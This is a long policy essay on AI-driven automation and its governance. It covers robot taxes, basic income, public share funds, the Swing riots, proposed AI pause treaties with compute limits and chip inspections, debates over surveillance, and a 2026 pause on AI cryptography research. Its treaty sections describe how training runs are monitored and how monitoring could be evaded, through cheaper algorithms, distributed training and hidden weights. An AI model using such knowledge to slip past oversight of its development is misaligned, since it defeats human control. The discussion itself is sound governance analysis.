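To set Lehr and Restrepo's tax, a government would have to know which jobs machines are replacing, how far pay is falling in each and how quickly people are leaving. The right rate differs by occupation. In the lowest-tax scenario, the 1996 rate would have been 4.5% on machines that replaced clerks and 6.1% on those that replaced production workers. Beraja and Zorzi's tax depends on how much displaced workers can borrow and how their spending changes over time, which they say researchers still need to measure. Acemoglu and Lensman's tax requires an estimate of future harm in every sector.

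Economists calculated the figures for routine jobs from pay records that ran to 2007, long after the best time to impose the tax, which is another example of Collingridge's dilemma. Automation is also harder to define when the machine is a general-purpose program. The same program may help one accounting firm serve more clients and let another dismiss half its staff.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a cruder measure for governments that cannot calculate a tax for every sector. They would let sectors with little potential for harm adopt the technology freely and ban it from the most dangerous ones until a set date. A single tax on all sectors can delay adoption but cannot make the dangerous sectors adopt last. Their measure requires only a rough ranking of dangers, which the EU's AI Act already provides in its list of high-risk uses.

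Governments could also stop encouraging automation. In the United States, taxes add about 25% to the cost of labor but only about 5% to the cost of software and equipment, according to Acemoglu's figures, cited by the journalist Chris Dorrell in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work people can). Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that automating the last tasks companies choose to automate adds little to productivity but still displaces workers. They find that lower taxes on labor would raise employment much more than the capital tax cuts the United States made between 2000 and 2018. Lowering taxes on labor would not require officials to decide which program had replaced which worker.

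Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, support taxing robots only while today's routine workers are still in the workforce. By the time those workers retire, younger people will have chosen other careers, so the reason for the tax will be gone. A government would still have to resist pressure to keep the tax, and protecting existing jobs can permanently shut out a technology.

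So far governments have done little to slow layoffs. Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation and that Nevada put an excise tax on autonomous vehicles. They suggest that companies could also pay severance when they replace people with machines. American law already requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and in 2025 New York began asking them to state on the notice form whether automation was a reason. Two months' notice is useful to a worker with savings, but it is much shorter than the delays in the models.

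Unions have won more than legislators have. In 2023 Hollywood writers struck for nearly five months and secured limits on the use of AI in scripts. The following year, American dockworkers demanded a complete ban on automated gates, cranes and trucks, and won protection against fully automated equipment instead. Such deals cover only workers whose strikes can stop something valuable.

### Cash when wages shrink

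The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose work Dorrell describes, modeled what happens to wages as machines take over more tasks. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse. They can collapse earlier if automation outpaces investment in the factories, equipment and other capital that would create new jobs. The economist Daniel Susskind thinks people may prefer or insist on human teachers, artists and doctors. That would preserve some jobs, though perhaps not enough for everyone who needs one.

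Lehr and Restrepo found little use for general assistance because only a minority of workers were displaced, so most of the money would go to people who had lost nothing. This objection to cash transfers gets weaker if most people lose their pay. A payment to everybody would then go mainly to people who had lost income, and no official would have to establish why someone was out of work.

The difficulty with a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with or without a job, is its cost. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, or about 11% of the economy's output and two-thirds of federal revenue in 2024. If output doubled, the same payment would take 5% or 6% of it, so a country could easily afford the payment during a singularity if it could tax the new income.

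Dorrell reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue. If wages halved and nothing else changed, American revenue would fall by about a third just as millions more people needed help. The owners of the machines would receive the income that workers lost, but governments tax owners less than workers and find them harder to tax.

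New Consensus' *These are the problems we'll be lucky enough to have* (2023), an essay on the mass replacement of workers by AI, predicts that governments would borrow at first, as they did during the pandemic. Borrowing works for a temporary loss of income. If the jobs never came back, the debt would grow every year, and a government that could no longer borrow might print money and cause runaway inflation.

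A lasting program therefore needs taxes on capital, meaning profits, dividends, rents and the machines themselves. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer asked what workers would choose by majority vote. They found that the best long-run policy for workers is to tax capital at a higher rate than labor and use the money for a partial basic income.

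Capital taxes can lead owners to invest less or move their money abroad. Dorrell cites researchers at the International Monetary Fund who modeled a 15% tax on capital income in Britain. In their model, many households gained, but total income fell by more than twice the revenue raised. A loss of that size would be hard to justify for an ordinary spending program, but easier to justify if most people had no other income. Taxes on unusually high profits may do less harm, because a company that earns far more than it needs to stay in business will probably keep operating after paying them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a special tax on AI companies, which he said was not in his economic interest. Such a tax would do little for countries without AI companies.

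### Owning part of the machines

The New Consensus essay imagines two small colonies on Mars, each of which receives robots that can do half of its work. In the first, people live on hourly wages, so half of them lose their income. In the second, everyone receives an equal share of what the colony produces, so half of them can rest. The example is too simple, since it leaves out who would keep working in the second colony and why, but it does show that automation impoverishes people only if their income depends on their work.

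A less drastic way to loosen that dependence is for the public to own shares. Norway has invested its oil revenue in a fund that owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, and the government spends a small part of the fund's value each year. Alaska's smaller oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually $1,000 to $2,000 in recent years. If AI moved income from wages to profits, such a fund would gain as wages fell. A country without AI companies could also profit if its fund held shares in foreign ones.

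A fund would have to be very large to pay everyone enough to live on. At a return of 4% above inflation, paying each person $12,000 a year takes $300,000 per person. Norway and Alaska built their funds with oil revenue. A government without such revenue would have to tax or borrow to buy the shares, and if it waited until AI had obviously transformed the economy, their price would already reflect the change. If it borrowed to buy early and AI fell short of expectations, taxpayers would bear the loss.

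Alternatively, a government could take its tax in shares. Suppose every large company had to issue new shares to a public fund each year, equal to 2% of its existing shares. After twenty years the fund would own about a third of each company. The company would pay no cash, though the other owners' stakes would shrink. The Swedish union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed a similar plan in the 1970s, in which unions would control the funds. Businesses fought it bitterly, and Sweden adopted only a much weaker version, which a later government abolished.

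Shares have an advantage over a yearly tax because owners can lobby against the tax at every budget, whereas the fund already has its stake. But a government that owns a third of an AI company may be reluctant to regulate it strictly. Miranda Bogen of the AI Governance Lab, whom Dorrell interviewed, asks whether governments that depend on the industry's wealth would answer to the public or to other interests. Citizens might also have less power to insist on their payments once the state no longer needed their labor.

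Much of this would be wasted effort if the singularity never came. In *Beneficial Precaution*, the law professor Edward Rubin therefore recommends preparations that would be worth having anyway. He would retrain unemployed people for service jobs, spend more on the arts, and have schools prepare people for leisure as well as work. Retraining would not replace the income of people no employer would hire, but little of the effort would be wasted if no singularity came. Rubin firmly expects that, without preparation, mass unemployment after a singularity would destroy democracy.

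### What people do when no one absorbs the loss

Historical evidence supports some of Rubin's fear. In England around 1800, farm laborers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830, laborers in Kent began smashing the machines, and over the next two years there were more than 3,000 riots, known as the Swing riots, in 45 counties.

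Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used farm surveys and old newspaper advertisements to locate threshing machines. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 13.6% where they found no machine and 26.1% where they found at least one. Farmers who feared riots may have avoided the machines, and poor parishes may have differed in other ways, so the economists also compared parishes by soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and soil affects how much wheat farmers grow. Parishes whose soil favored the machines had more riots.

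The size of the effect is much less certain. A simple comparison links each extra machine to about 0.4 more riots, while the comparison by soil gives more than six. Advertisements must have missed many machines, which would make the first figure too low, but such a wide gap is a reason not to rely on the second figure. The pattern of riots is more informative. People who could move or had something to fall back on were less likely to riot. Parishes near industrial towns, where laborers could find other work, had fewer riots, and the machines led to more riots where landowners had enclosed the common land that poor families had relied on.

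The army put down the riots and the courts passed 252 death sentences, though few were carried out. The riots may still have slowed the adoption of machines. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that new technology spread more slowly in the riot areas for decades afterwards, and that people there took out fewer patents.

The riots may also have helped to extend the vote. At most 3% of the English population could vote in 1830, and the Whig party wanted to include more property owners. Its bill passed the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301, and the government called an election to win a safer majority. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. Reformers gained more seats where there had been more riots nearby, after allowing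 for how each place had voted in 1830. By the most cautious estimate, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gains. If the riots had broken out in places that already favored reform, they might also predict the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of the rioting, but they do not.

The Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population. The laborers who had rioted still could not vote, though fear of them had helped win representation for people with more property.

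*What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) later examined how members of parliament voted on the bill in March 1831. It found that rural violence made no difference, urban violence had some influence, and peaceful campaigning and mass support played an important part. This is compatible with the earlier result, since voters who lived among the riots may have been more frightened than politicians in London. But the two results do not support the idea that riots reliably bring reform. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, did, however, find the same link between credible threats and reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

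The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a theory of why rulers under threat would share power instead of just handing out money. Everyone knows that rulers can stop the payments once the unrest ends, whereas the right to vote is harder to take back. By the same logic, a basic income that a frightened government introduces during a wave of layoffs may not last unless its recipients keep some power to defend it.

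In democracies, people who suffer an economic shock can turn to extreme parties instead of rioting. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) examines politics after financial crises from 1870 to 2014. The study covers more than 800 elections and more than 100 crises in 20 democracies (*The political aftermath of financial crises*, VoxEU). The published version, *Going to extremes* (2016), reports that far-right parties increased their share of the vote by 30% on average after a crisis, so a party with 10% of the vote would rise to 13%.

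They did not find the same shift after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks that were not financial. Hardship alone therefore does not seem to be enough to cause it. One possible explanation is that voters blame a financial crisis on bankers and the politicians who rescue them, but may attribute a recession to bad luck. If so, voters might react to mass layoffs that visibly enriched a few AI companies more as they do to a financial crisis than to a recession.

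The closest evidence on automation comes from Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), who studied robots and voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a taxi, so a person's current job is a poor guide to how much robots have affected them. The researchers therefore used age, sex, education and region to estimate what work each person would probably have done before robots arrived. They combined this with how easily machines could do that work and how fast the country was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to immigration and tradition. However, industrial robots spread over decades, so the study cannot show how voters would react to job losses that happened within a few years.

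The Great Depression is closer to that case, and democracies fared very differently in it. Unemployment in Germany was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power. In the United States it was about 25%, and Franklin Roosevelt, who took office that year, introduced federal relief, public jobs and, in 1935, unemployment insurance. American democracy was also far older and better established than Germany's, so relief does not fully explain why it survived.

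## Slowing or stopping the technology at its source

Payments can replace a lost wage, but they cannot undo the release of an engineered pathogen or take power back from someone who has seized it. Some people would rather prevent shocks like these by stopping the dangerous technology before anyone builds it. People were debating whether governments could do this, and how much freedom people would lose, before modern AI existed.

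### Relinquishment and its first critics

Vinge gave the standard argument against restraint in 1993. He wrote that even if every government understood and feared the threat, research would continue because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage. Laws against the research would only ensure that someone else developed the technology first. This argument assumes that rivals cannot agree to restraint and verify that everyone complies.

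Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, thought dangerous technologies could be stopped at their source. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay for *Wired*, he worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because small groups might use them without the rare materials that nuclear weapons require. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, and treaties had since banned both biological and chemical weapons. Joy wanted inspections to enforce similar limits in the new fields, and an oath by scientists to refuse dangerous work. He admitted that inspections on this scale would conflict with privacy and trade secrets.

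The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, shared many of Joy's fears but accepted only narrow bans, such as one on nanomachines that can copy themselves in the wild. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that broad relinquishment would deprive people of cures, require a totalitarian system to enforce it, and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. Max More, who had predicted a "Surge" instead of a singularity, made the same objection about enforcement in a 2000 reply to Joy.

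Joy's example of biological weapons is less encouraging than he suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. But the convention had no inspections, so its failure shows the weakness of unverified promises and is little evidence about verified ones.

Kurzweil's objection depends on what inspectors would have to monitor. In 2000 an AI researcher needed little more than an ordinary computer, so enforcing a ban would have meant watching everyone who owned one. The most capable AI now depends on thousands of specialized chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can find these buildings without watching everyone.

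### How a restraint regime would work

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that relies on this change. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that campaigns against building superintelligence with current methods.

The regime would start with the United States and China, since neither would stop for long while the other continued. In 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The two governments would form an executive council and bring in other countries by offering them security and access to AI, or by threatening sanctions.

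The treaty would then limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train any one model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could legally train a model on that scale again. People could keep using existing models.

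To enforce a limit on training, governments have to know where the chips are. They would trace existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to register because a handful of factories make nearly all of them. Anyone who wanted to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to put them in a monitored data center. The treaty can leave small clusters alone, at least at first, because an H100 at half its peak speed does roughly 5 × 10^14 operations a second, and 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10^24.

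Inspectors in the data centers would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones (inference). At first they would need constant physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might report what the chips were doing, so that inspectors could visit less often and allow more kinds of use. The United States and China would each verify compliance independently, because neither would trust the other's assurances.

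Because better algorithms get more ability out of the same chips, the treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people defeat the monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers, and check that approved training runs used only approved methods. Work on narrower AI, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

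Treaty members would use export controls and sanctions against a country that refused to take part, and eventually disrupt its work by other means. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later paper from the same institute, says that extreme cases might call for military force. Enforcing the treaty could therefore start a war.

The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of reliably making AI systems do what people intend, which might take decades. In the meantime, the world would go without whatever medicines and income better AI would have brought. Scher and colleagues think this is worthwhile even if the chance of human extinction is only 10%, though someone who puts the chance at 0.01% could reasonably disagree. Scher and colleagues also concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign an agreement.

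### Falling compute needs multiply the places to watch

A fixed limit on training compute gets weaker over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

operations needed = operations needed today / r^t

Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 for r, the factor by which the computation needed for a given ability falls each year. An ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 4 × 10^23 in five years if r is 3, or about 3 × 10^22 in two years if r is 60.

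Suppose the world has ten million H100s and a developer is willing to wait 100 days for a training run to finish. Dividing all the chips into clusters just large enough for the run gives the largest number of sites that could carry it out, and so the most that inspectors would have to check.

| | Operations needed | Chips for a 100-day run | Largest possible number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 23,000 | 430 |
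| After five years at threefold | 4 × 10^23 | 95 | 105,000 |
| After two years at sixtyfold | 3 × 10^22 | 7 | 1.4 million |

The real numbers would be lower, since most chips sit in large data centers. Still, a few hundred sites is fewer than the world's nuclear power reactors, which international inspectors already know how to visit. A hundred thousand sites would include many ordinary offices and universities. Seven chips would fit in a spare room, and the treaty's 16-chip limit would no longer cover them.

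The 10^24 limit would become ineffective even sooner. An ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^24 after a little more than four years at the threefold rate, or after about fourteen months at the sixtyfold rate. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to inspect smaller clusters and forbid more harmless work.

This is why Scher and colleagues insist on restricting research, although they say doing so is normally a bad idea. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, the hundredfold gap between 10^26 and 10^24 would last about 25 years, but nobody knows whether they would work that well. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design on which most language models are built, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate. Another such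 advance could close the gap years sooner, and inspectors might not hear of it in time.

### How governments could lose the option

A government that sees no need for restraint today might still want the option to impose it later. Barnett's paper covers ways that option could disappear, many of which involve ordinary commercial progress.

Governments might lose track of AI chips. Companies sell more chips to more countries every year, smugglers move others, and states may not let rivals inspect military sites that contain them. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of the world's chips, the missing 1% might be enough for a dangerous training run. Governments also need monitoring devices that they trust to withstand tampering by another state. Without such devices, they may have to switch the chips off and lose the benefits of existing AI.

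The training limit could also stop separating dangerous models from safe ones. Besides cheaper training, Barnett mentions methods that spread a training run over many small sites, and models that become more capable when run for longer. He considers the spread of hardware difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since published ideas can't be withdrawn.

Restraint gets much harder once a catastrophically dangerous model exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and those of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A company could delete its own copies but could not prove to a foreign government that none remained. Governments would then have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, down to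 quite small clusters. A restraint regime therefore works best if it begins before a model exists that clearly justifies it, when voters and politicians have the least reason to accept it.

The obstacles might also be political. People may come to depend on AI at work and at home, AI companies will lobby against limits, and a war between the United States and China would rule out mutual inspection. Barnett thinks some of these problems are reversible. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

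Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should act early. That gives little guidance on how early, but the first steps he recommends would cost far less than a ban. Governments would track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and encourage small users to rent computing power remotely instead of buying chips.

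Even these steps carry a political risk. Barnett's plan favors large data centers because they are easier to find, whereas Collingridge wanted societies to prefer many small units to a few huge ones because mistakes in small units are easier to correct. A government that can locate and switch off every large data center can stop a reckless developer, but it can also shut down a company whose product helps the opposition.

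### Would a long pause need a world police state?

Kurzweil's objection has a modern version, which opponents of an AI pause developed in 2023. It has five steps.

1. A pause would probably last, because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe, and some past moratoria on other technologies became permanent.
2. The more valuable AI is, the more a country gains by breaking the ban. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, and AI promises far more wealth than a tax haven earns.
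3. Training keeps getting cheaper, so in the end small groups anywhere could break the ban.
4. To prevent this, governments would have to stop the improvement of both chips and algorithms, and a small team can invent an algorithm and share it as easily as any other idea.
5. Only a world authority that watched people closely and censored research could do all this for more than a few decades.

Training an AI of human ability might eventually take only 10^24 operations, based on one estimate of how much computing the human brain does. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million. Its price has historically halved every two or three years, so if a ban on chip production made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress would cancel the increase within about seven to ten years. An authority enforcing a pause might also do damage that outlasts the pause. East and West Germans, for example,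 still vote differently more than three decades after reunification. The opponents who make this argument are not certain of it, and at least some would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent.

Another version is a dilemma. If only some countries pause, the least cautious researchers will move to the others or work for them remotely. If every country pauses, the institutions needed to enforce it will raise the risk of permanent tyranny. In both cases, safety researchers would have to test their ideas on old models while chips kept improving. If chips doubled in performance for the same price every two and a half years, they would be 16 times better after ten years and 256 times better after twenty. Lifting the pause all at once would then cause a sudden jump in AI ability. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has this last problem, because it lets factories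 go on making chips. They concede that a country that broke the agreement might move quickly.

The fifth step is the easiest to dispute, because inspectors can check what a data center is training without reading anyone's messages. The ban on research does require governments to watch people, but if 20,000 researchers are capable of such work, that is about one person in 400,000. Interviews about their work and limits on what they could publish would be a serious loss of liberty for those researchers. This would still be far less intrusive than a camera on every citizen, which Bostrom imagined for a world where anyone could build a weapon of mass destruction.

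How much surveillance a pause would require depends on how long it lasts. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the training run that needs 23,000 chips today would need 95 after five years. After ten years, a single chip could finish it in about six weeks. Inspecting data centers and fairly large offices could therefore be enough for a five-year pause, but not for a ten-year one unless the limits on research had greatly slowed the improvement of algorithms. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would be morally undesirable. The argument that a pause would require a police state is thus weak against a short pause, but much stronger against the pause of several decades that they think may be necessary.

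A legislature could keep a pause short by setting an end date and requiring a new vote to extend it. It could also make the pause conditional, for instance by ending it when developers passed an agreed safety test. According to the first step of the argument, politicians would keep voting for extensions. Some would, but they would have to defend each vote in public, and the growing wealth on offer would create a strong lobby against extension. The first two steps are also partly in tension. If the rewards of AI are so large that no country could resist them, it is hard to see why every government would keep extending the ban.

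Norms can also partly replace enforcement. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, and preventing it has not required a world police force. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and no wave of imitators followed. But a norm against developing better AI would face much more pressure, because better AI earns a great deal of money and cloning a person would earn very little. The norm would have the best chance of holding among AI researchers, since a secret project needs many of them and any one could report it.

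Scher and colleagues argue instead that racing ahead is the greater danger to freedom. They accept that a government could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers. But if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they say, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That is a strong argument if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. If it is decades away, the world would be accepting a definite loss of liberty to prevent one that might never happen. The treaty also gives the most power to two governments that people in other countries could not vote out. Their main protection would be that the council's authority covered only chips and a narrow field of research.

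### Calls to slow down in 2026

The idea of a pause returned in June 2026, when Anthropic, one of the leading developers, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It argues that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop work on the most advanced models, so that safety research and social institutions could keep up. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted, and Favaro and Clark thought that AI able to build its own successors might arrive before most institutions were ready.

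Their conditions were that several well-funded laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms, and that each be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also need to state what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. If such a system existed, they expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause along with the others. The company would not have to do anything until its rivals agreed. They argued that a laboratory that paused alone would mainly change who was in the lead. This is close to Vinge's reasoning, except that he thought restraint hopeless, while Anthropic wants to build the means of verification.

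Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and that the equipment has many innocent uses. Earlier arms-control systems took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark doubt there is that much time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the plan an extremely complex form of arms control and argues that the race cannot slow down.

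The Internet Governance Project, a group of researchers on internet policy, objected that persuading rival states to commit to a pause is harder than knowing how to verify one. The group had learned this from its own attempt to promote a neutral international body for tracing cyberattacks. It also thinks that a pause that worked would mean systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. A treaty on large clusters would not require that much at first, but it could lead there as the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls.

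The group also feared that talk of catastrophe would lead security agencies to take charge. Two days before Anthropic's proposal appeared, an executive order set up a voluntary program that let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before developers shared them with other trusted partners.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are so great. He nevertheless wants laws that would slow the most advanced work and set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He had already called for a slowdown in a September essay, as Lotz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei would cooperate with China on safety while continuing to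 deny it advanced chips. These two aims are hard to combine, because China has less reason to accept a slower pace if the agreement also preserves an American lead.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Anthropic put off the first main phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security. A leading company can evidently withstand a short delay without a treaty, but it is much more doubtful that it could withstand a delay of a year.

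### The request to pause cryptography research

While companies debated a general slowdown, the American government quietly asked for a narrow one. During 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret on the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

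The companies had told the government months earlier. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the news alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, and that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work. Some officials feared that China could steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, Google in November and Anthropic since October. The joint statement does not mention a pause, but it says that the two companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

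According to the same Reuters story, the NSA was considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, insisting on seeing significant findings first, and limiting what commercial users could do with AI in this field. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption, which he called a special case.

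Restricting knowledge in this way is harder to verify than restricting compute. An inspector in a data center may be able to tell that chips are running a model, but a search for weaknesses in a cipher looks much like any other mathematics, so the government has to rely on researchers to leave certain questions alone. It could arrange this quickly here because only a few companies had models good enough to matter, and they were already talking to the NSA.

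Other countries had made no such promise. The security expert Christopher Soghoian, quoted by Yang (2026) in a Chinese account of the Reuters story, objected that foreign companies could freely do the same research and that nobody can monopolize mathematical discoveries. By then, Anthropic had held back for almost two months, and one estimate put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI also warned that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

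A delay can be useful even if, as Vinge argued, someone else eventually makes the same advance. Safer cryptography already exists, and the two companies plan to move their own systems to it by mid-2027. If a pause keeps attackers from learning the weaknesses for a few months, other organizations have time to do the same. But the pause also stops researchers who might find the next weakness in time to warn people. It is easiest to defend while it is short and covers methods of attack that already have a remedy, but few of the dangers that worried Joy have one.

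The secrecy is harder to defend. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and mostly approves of it. But voters cannot punish or reward a decision they have not heard about, even though the officials may have had excellent reasons for it. Some foreign cryptographers could also lose the right to see their own results if the government classified them, according to one of the people in Yang's account.

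### What American law allows

In the United States, the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop people from publishing. Courts presume that an order blocking publication, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

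Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 a federal judge relied partly on this law to block the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the law was constitutional.

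No comparable law covers AI or cryptography. The executive order on ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it exempts basic research that has no clear connection to national security. A president therefore cannot simply classify a theorem that a private company discovered with its own money. Congress could pass something like the Atomic Energy Act for AI, but the courts would probably have to decide the question that the *Progressive* case left open.

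The U.S. government has already had to loosen its control over cryptography. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it, and it counted posting the software online as export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code was protected speech but added that the government had more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

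By that reasoning, a limit on the size of training runs would be fairly safe in court because it regulates the use of machines, but a ban on publishing a better training algorithm would be a prior restraint on speech. Private experiments fall in between, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether the First Amendment protects research itself. A treaty would not remove the problem. Four justices wrote in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from constitutional limits, and the Court has followed that principle since. American courts would be most likely to strike down the limits on research, which are the part of the regime that would keep the compute threshold from losing its effect.

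The government has a stronger position when people have agreed to keep quiet. Employees with access to secrets commonly sign agreements to submit their writing for review, and in 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer. If the NSA required clearances for cryptography work, it could use contracts to keep researchers quiet even where it might not be able to do so by law. The companies would then have to seek exemptions for their many foreign experts or leave the work to Americans.

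A request is easier still, because a company that agrees to it has nothing to challenge in court. But in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors threatening notices. An AI company that depends on the government for contracts and export licenses might feel similar pressure. Four publishers brought the Rhode Island case, however, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with the NSA has little reason to sue.

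## Surveillance to prevent dangerous uses

Limits on chips and research come too late once a dangerous ability has spread. If thousands of people could make a deadly virus with equipment they already owned, a government could try to catch the few who meant to use it, or it could reduce the harm an attack would do. To catch them in time, it would have to watch a great many people who had no plans to attack anyone.

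### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity cannot uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks it has avoided drawing a black ball so far mostly by luck.

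Nuclear weapons could have been easy to make. In fact, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But suppose physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and batteries, and they could not have kept the method secret for long because other physicists would have rediscovered it. If even one person in a million had wanted to destroy a city, many cities would have been destroyed.

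A machine that supplied the skill needed for an attack could be a black ball even if most people still found the work difficult. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same five could make a virus that killed billions, only one such group would have to succeed to cause a global catastrophe.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three parts:

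- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose the act.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
- People have varied motives. Most care a good deal about their own interests, but a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

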